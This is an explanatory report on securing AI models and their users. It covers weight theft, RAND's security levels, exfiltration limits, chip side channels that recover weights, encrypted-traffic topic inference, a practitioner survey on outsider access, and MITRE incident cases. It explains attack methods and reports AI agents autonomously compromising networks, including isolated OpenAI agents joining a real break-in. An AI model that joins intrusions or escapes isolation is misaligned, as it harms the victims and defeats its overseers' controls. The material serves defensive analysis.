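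In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft counts stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years.

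Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

A Justice Department official said that Ding had "abused his privileged access". Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of misuse by a legitimate user in 1975.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

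The most widely used account of how to protect weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get access to a model's weights. Attackers had already used most of them against other targets. The table gives RAND's nine categories and, for each, the position an attacker would usually start from.

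| Category | Methods | Example | Usual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about | Intruder |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Intruder |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind a login system | Intruder |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy | Intruder |
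| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction and distillation | Ordinary user or supplier |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Side channels and wiretaps | Observer |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in a data centre | Intruder |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor that has access | Supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired | Insider |

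An attacker needs only one route that works, so strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company could encrypt its weights perfectly and still lose them because someone left an extra copy on a test server.

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of what it adds |
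|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login and least privilege |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with the number of copies controlled |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Limits on outgoing data that are built into hardware |
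| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND first addresses insiders at SL3, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached only SL2. At SL3, researchers work with the weights through programs that make copying difficult, and the security team has to examine those programs closely. For example, a researcher could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight at a time.

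SL3 also limits how many people hold each kind of access. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights could never be secure unless the total number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impossible.

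They agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than the higher levels. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3's measures would stop everyone to the view that nothing would seriously slow the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

### How long a model takes to leave

Large models have one natural protection, which is their size. If N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits stored for each and r the number of bytes that can leave per second, the time needed to copy the model is

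t = N·b / (8·r)

The 8 converts bits to bytes. Take a model with one trillion parameters. RAND advises assuming that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, because models quantised that far still work well. The thief then has to move 1 trillion × 4 / 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 gigabytes (GB). RAND's examples of limits, compared with an ordinary fast connection, give these times:

| Connection | Rate | Time to move 500 GB |
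|---|---|---|
| No limit, one gigabit per second | 125 megabytes a second | 67 minutes |
| One server with a strict limit | 400 kilobytes an hour | about 143 years |
| One researcher's quota | 1 GB a month | about 42 years |
| Fifty researchers' quotas together | 50 GB a month | 10 months |

The last row shows why the limit has to cover everyone together. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year. The strict server releases 3.5 GB a year, or 0.7% of this model. Fifty quotas of 1 GB a month would release 600 GB a year, so an intruder who controlled all fifty accounts could copy the whole model in ten months. RAND warns that with some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, which would cut the time to two and a half months. A company with a model of this size would need smaller quotas or fewer accounts than RAND's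 example allows.

RAND's experts were divided on these limits too. Some considered them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought they wouldn't work and would seriously hinder honest researchers. A limit enforced by software fails if the attacker takes over that software, which is why SL4 enforces it in hardware. Network limits also don't prevent someone from physically removing a disk that holds the weights.

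Limits on outgoing data protect secrets that fit in a document much less than they protect weights. If a page of plain text takes about 3 kilobytes, Ding's 2,000 pages would come to 6 megabytes, which could pass through even the strict server's limit in 15 hours. A later RAND report found that algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model, are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and systems.

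### What developers claim in 2026

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it protects weights. Its protections are called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a level on the company's own scale, not RAND's. They include preliminary limits on outgoing data, which let its security systems block traffic when unusual volumes suggest that someone is copying a model.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of a 186-page company document, lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several unknown software flaws. It says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop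 such insiders or states.

The protections are therefore meant to stop most of the attackers in RAND's SL3, but they fall short on insiders and don't reach SL4. Outsiders can't check even this, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't say which six.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry once AI can dramatically speed up AI research. The company commits to ambitious research projects on security but doesn't promise to reach that level by itself. It argues that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to protect itself while others carried on. In November it said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the recommendation now applies even though the protection doesn't exist yet.

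Google DeepMind also used RAND's scale in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities. These were recommendations for the industry, not a claim that the company had reached those levels.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND counted one definite leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing LLaMA and Miqu. In both cases, people who already had the files leaked them.

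A lack of public reports is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded in stealing weights. RAND's government experts said that the public never learns of most operations by well-resourced states. A thief who copies a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner might notice only unusual traffic or a rival's model that behaves suspiciously like its own.

News reports sometimes describe unauthorised use of a model as a leak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had released only to selected organisations. Nobody took weights, and Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it.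 A developer can end API access by cancelling the key, but it can't revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

The security officer David Lindner told Fortune (2026) that unauthorised access to Mythos Preview was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to it. His reasoning applies even more to weights, and supports the experts who wanted RAND's numbers kept low.

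Anthropic expects the threat of weight theft to grow, partly because it runs its models in more data centres, and not all of them are equally secure. It also says that identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities in other ways, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

### AI makes intrusion cheaper

Breaking into a well-defended company has traditionally taken skilled people a long time. RAND's scale relies on this when it sorts attackers largely by money and expertise. In 2024 RAND put the market price of one unknown software flaw at $10,000 to $2.5 million, and the buyer still needed someone who could use it. An AI agent that can do the skilled work lets a poorer attacker attempt break-ins that only a richer one could attempt before.

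The UK AI Security Institute measures this on simulated company networks. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had compromised even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so that April.

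The test was easier than a real attack in three ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A real attacker using OpenAI's service would have to get past the safeguards first, and a company's security staff might notice the attempt. The $168 is therefore not what it would cost to break into an AI developer, but it is so far below the wages of a skilled team that an attacker could afford hundreds of failed attempts.

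METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had joined a break-in at the company Hugging Face in July. In September, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted in which suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals had used Claude.

A company that could stop a criminal group in 2024 may therefore not be able to stop the same group today. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, but an attacker needs only one that they haven't repaired. Easier intrusion strengthens the case for measures that don't depend on keeping every intruder out, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Under such a limit, 500 gigabytes take just as long to copy out however skilled the intruder is.

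Developers also run many agents inside their own networks, and these agents may have more access than most employees. Anthropic's policy includes AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor.

### Reading a model from a chip's emissions

Someone close enough to the hardware or the network can learn about a model without logging in to anything, by measuring side channels. These include a chip's radio emissions, power use and timing, which all depend slightly on the numbers it is processing.

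In *CSI NN* (2019), Lejla Batina and colleagues used this to recover a small neural network from a microcontroller, a cheap chip used in wearable devices and cameras. They held a probe near the chip, fed the network inputs they knew and recorded the chip's emissions. When a chip handles a number, the signal tends to be stronger if the number has more 1s in binary. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so the researchers could predict how strong the signal should be for each guess at a weight.

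Suppose the secret weight is a whole number and the observer is considering 3, 4 and 5. For an input of 3, a weight of 5 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four 1s. The other predictions work the same way:

| Input | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if the weight is 4 | 1s if the weight is 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |

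Only the predictions for 5 rise and fall with the measurements. Real signals are much noisier and real weights aren't small whole numbers, so the researchers took many measurements and chose the guess whose predictions correlated best with them. They worked through the network one layer at a time. They inferred the number of layers and neurons from the pattern of the signal, and the network's mathematical functions from the timing of certain steps. For a network that read handwritten digits, the recovered copy was 98.15% accurate, compared with 98.16% for the original.

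The attack works well on a small chip that does one multiplication after another. A data-centre chip does thousands at once, so their signals overlap, and an outsider would have to get past guards to place a probe. A company that sells devices containing a model is more exposed, because any buyer can take one home and measure it.

Side channels were among the subjects RAND's experts disagreed on most. RAND's SL4 bans unauthorised devices near the weights and protects against simple eavesdropping on emissions. SL5 adds deliberate noise and makes the model take the same time for every answer, which would also stop attackers from estimating its size by timing it.

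### Topics in encrypted chat traffic

Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft published in November 2025, exposes a chatbot's users rather than its weights. The attacker observes encrypted network traffic, and could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. Encryption hides the words of a conversation, but not the size or timing of each data packet. Most chatbots send an answer a few tokens at a time as the model writes it, so the packet sizes and the gaps between packets form a pattern that depends on the answer.

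Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent these to 28 language models along with thousands of unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to identify the money laundering questions from packet sizes and timing. The classifiers did this almost perfectly for most of the models.

A real observer would face far more unrelated conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about ten false alarms for every conversation it could catch. Microsoft estimated that at this ratio, for many of the models, an observer could set the classifier strictly enough to raise no false alarms and still catch at least 5% of the conversations on the topic. That would be of little use for following one person, but a government watching millions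 of people could find some of those who ask about a forbidden subject.

The observer has to choose the topic in advance and collect examples of it, and can't read the conversation. After Microsoft's warning, OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft began adding random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, which hides the piece's true size. Sending tokens in larger groups also helps, but makes the answer appear less smoothly. The researchers found that such measures weakened the attack but didn't fully prevent it.

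For the leaked models and the two side channels the four facts are:

- Where the attacker stood: for LLaMA and Miqu, an insider, in the sense that the owner had given the leaker or the leaker's employer the files. For the side channels, an observer beside the chip or on the network.
- Which permission the attack used: the recipient's right to hold and read the weights. The observers used none that the model's owner had granted.
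- Whether any access rule was broken: for Miqu, none in obtaining the files, but passing them on was an unauthorised release. The same is true of LLaMA if an approved recipient leaked it. Measuring a device one owns or traffic one already carries breaks no access rule of the system, though entering a data centre to place a probe would.
- What would have removed that access: letting recipients query the model on the owner's servers without sending them the files. For the side channels, keeping strangers away from the chip, and hiding the size and timing of encrypted messages.

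## How much access outsiders have in practice

Outsiders can't use a query-only attack against a company that doesn't let them send queries, so the danger of the attacks in the earlier sections depends partly on how companies set up their systems. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access, and compared the answers with the access that published attacks assume.

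### The sample and the questions

The researchers ran the survey between 21 April and 6 July 2023. They recruited unpaid respondents through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI practitioners. About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28.4% at companies with more than 1,000.

In an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, the researchers mainly asked whether third parties could access the training data, the model's parameters, the test data and the outputs. They defined a third party as anyone at all, but grouped a company's clients with its employees, so the figures probably miss some of the access that paying customers have. In several of the cases above, the attacker was a paying customer.

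Almost a third of the respondents (32.8%) let third parties send inputs and see the outputs, but kept the training data and weights closed. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access, and only 1.8% gave them access to everything. Another 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders without showing them the outputs, which is roughly the access that the sender of the EchoLeak email would have had.

| Attack | What outsiders must be able to reach | Share of respondents' systems |
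|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Backdoor planted by editing the training data directly | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |

### Training data and outside models

Only 6.6% of respondents said third parties could access their training data directly, and 71.6% said it was closed. But of those with closed data, about 42% took at least 1% of it from public sources, where an outsider might have planted malicious data.

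Grosse and colleagues criticise poisoning research for assuming too much control. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 changed between 10% and 30% of the training data, but they found that few of their respondents took a share in that range from public sources. That finding is unreliable, because the questionnaire printed in the paper has no answer between 15% and 25%. The percentage of data poisoned may also matter less than they thought, since 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text.

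Suppliers have more opportunities to attack. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, only 24.3% used no outside models, and 88.8% used open-source code. Almost all of these companies therefore had suppliers to worry about, though a malicious supplier would still have to get a particular company to install a particular file.

### Query budgets

Black-box attacks also need enough queries, and evasion can take from dozens to many thousands. The table compares how many queries respondents allowed over a model's lifetime with how many the attacks in two earlier reviews needed.

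| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | | |
| No answer | 19.1% | | |

Companies tended to allow either almost no queries or an unlimited number, while the attacks in 34 of the 51 papers needed between 100 and 100,000. This mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system without a limit, and because nearly a third of the 44.4% of respondents who allowed queries at all fell between the two extremes.

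Attacks that need fewer queries can reach more systems. An attack that takes 100,000 queries could reach only the systems that allow more than that (1.1% of the sample) or have no limit (15.6%), a total of 16.7%. One that takes just under 100 could reach every system that allows at least 100, about 29% of the sample, and some of those that allow fewer, for a total of at most 44.4%. Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on attacks that need few queries.

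### Gaps in the answers

Seventy of the 271 respondents skipped at least one question, and the percentages above include them in the total. Among those who answered the question about how many queries they allow, 45% allowed none and 19% set no limit.

Some answers also conflict. In response to one question, 48.1% said third parties had no access to test data, which the researchers took to mean that outsiders couldn't query the model. But when asked how many queries outsiders could make, only 36.5% said none. Some respondents may have thought "test data" meant the examples a developer keeps back to check accuracy.

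Respondents could report only the access they knew about. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed container registries (online storage for packaged software) and 1,453 exposed AI models. Strangers could write to 70% of the registries. The owners of those registries might well have told a survey that their models were closed.

The fieldwork is also more than three years old. The researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results contain little evidence about the assistants and agents that companies have since connected to email and the web.

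Respondents who knew more about security did not give outsiders less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on the business model or the application instead. This seems likely, since a company that sells predictions has to let customers request them.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Outsiders with enough access to carry out an attack from the research literature may still prefer something easier. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial examples a low priority.

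When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined a commercial phishing detector that had given uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in its training data, and the few that the researchers studied in detail used tricks known for decades.

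A case in MITRE's catalogue shows how simple a successful attack can be. A man used stolen identities to get fake driving licences with photos of himself in wigs. When the identity service ID.me asked for a selfie to compare with a licence, he wore the same wig. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million before he was caught and sent to prison.

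Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, the first of which are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. Because the verdict draws on more than one layer and isn't immediate, a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected the verdict.

Finally, they argue that counting queries leaves out the time people spend on an attack. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Although the winners used fewer queries, they were the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars.

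### When a hardened model is worth having

Defenders face costs too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with one hardened against adversarial examples. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. If every attack fools the ordinary model and the hardened one handles attacks as well as anything else, the error rates are:

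Ordinary: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + A·p

Hardened: 1 − A + z

If all mistakes are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only when z is less than A·p. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, hardening must therefore reduce accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The adversarially trained image classifier described earlier lost about 10.5 points from 93.07%, so hardening it would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than 11% of its inputs.

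Mistakes are rarely equally harmful, however. If one in every 100 inputs is an attack, hardening that classifier would add about ten ordinary mistakes per 100 inputs and stop at most one attack. That could be worthwhile for a bank but not for a photo album. Raff and colleagues single out banks, governments and companies that supply models to others as having good reason to make their models robust despite the drawbacks.

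### Whether the attacks are missing or unseen

Apruzzese and colleagues admitted in their talk that they could not yet prove their claim. Their phishing study examined pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so it would have missed a well-made adversarial page, which the detector would classify as harmless with high confidence. Successful evasions may also go unreported, because the attacker has no reason to report them and the victim may see only another unwanted email.

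*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others instead of a new search. It also states that a real attacker does not have white-box access to a deployed model, but this overlooks insiders, intruders and published models.

Attackers may also get similar results without gradients, as Square Attack does by trying random changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers could evade a malware detector by fuzzing, which is a similar random search. A company that ignored adversarial examples because attackers don't compute gradients would still be exposed to such attacks.

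Raff and colleagues agree that most companies should not harden their models now, but they expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their ordinary security. The argument that these attacks take too much effort also dates from a time when attackers had to supply the expertise themselves. AI agents can now do much of the skilled work of breaking into a network, and they could presumably do the same for an evasion attack. The evidence supports giving simple attacks priority, but it gives much weaker support for expecting the others to stay rare.

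### What recorded attackers used

MITRE's catalogue labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the 40 entries numbered 1 to 16 and 42 to 65, which include the oldest and many of the newest, 28 are exercises and 12 are incidents.

| Incident | How the attacker got access | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, 2016 | Sent it abusive messages, from which it learned | Ordinary user |
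| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Fooled the face check at login with a hijacked camera feed | Ordinary user with a false identity |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to this malware-sharing site | Public contributor |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Registered for a private code store that accepted anyone by mistake | Intruder |
| PyTorch, 2022 | Published a package with the same name as one that PyTorch needs | Supplier |
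| Storm-2139, 2024 | Used customers' exposed credentials for Microsoft's AI service | Ordinary user with stolen credentials |
| Skynet malware, 2025 | Put instructions for AI malware scanners inside the program | Public contributor |
| LAMEHUG malware, 2025 | Sent it from a hacked government email account | Intruder |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Changed the coding assistant's extension with a GitHub token that allowed too much | Intruder, then supplier |
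| SesameOp malware, 2025 | Controlled a hacked computer through OpenAI's API | Intruder |
| Postmark plug-in, 2025 | Published a useful email tool, then made it copy every email to the attacker | Supplier |
| Claude distillation, 2026 | Opened or bought thousands of accounts | Ordinary user |

In five of the twelve attacks, the attacker only needed to write to a chatbot, upload a file or publish a package, which anyone could do. Four attackers were intruders and two used other people's identities or credentials. Whether the distillation accounts were unauthorised is disputed. MITRE doesn't describe any of the twelve as using a model's weights or calculating a gradient. Two of the attacks failed. The instructions in Skynet didn't work on the models researchers tried, and a syntax error stopped the malicious code in Amazon Q.

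MITRE's "incident" and "exercise" labels need careful reading. The "attackers" at Clearview were security researchers, yet MITRE counts the case as an incident. It counts EchoLeak and the Proofpoint attack as exercises, although both worked on real products. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) refers to "incidents" involving the agent platform OpenClaw, but the catalogue lists all four OpenClaw cases added that month as exercises. In one of them, 16 real users ran a researcher's harmless test skill within eight hours.

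The number of cases is also a poor measure of how fast attacks are growing. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 case studies as of that September. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new ones from a project with industry that also made cases easier to submit. Better collection alone could account for much of that increase.

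*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* sorts cases from the AI Incident Database by the access they involved. It classifies four of the cases numbered 3 to 8 as conventional attacks, to which model access doesn't apply, and the other two as white-box. The white-box label doesn't show that anyone computed a gradient, but it is a reason not to assume that real attackers never have the weights.

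Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that conventional attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker already has access to the computers that run them. An intruder who can edit a spam filter's weights, or the code that acts on its output, doesn't need to craft an email that fools the filter.
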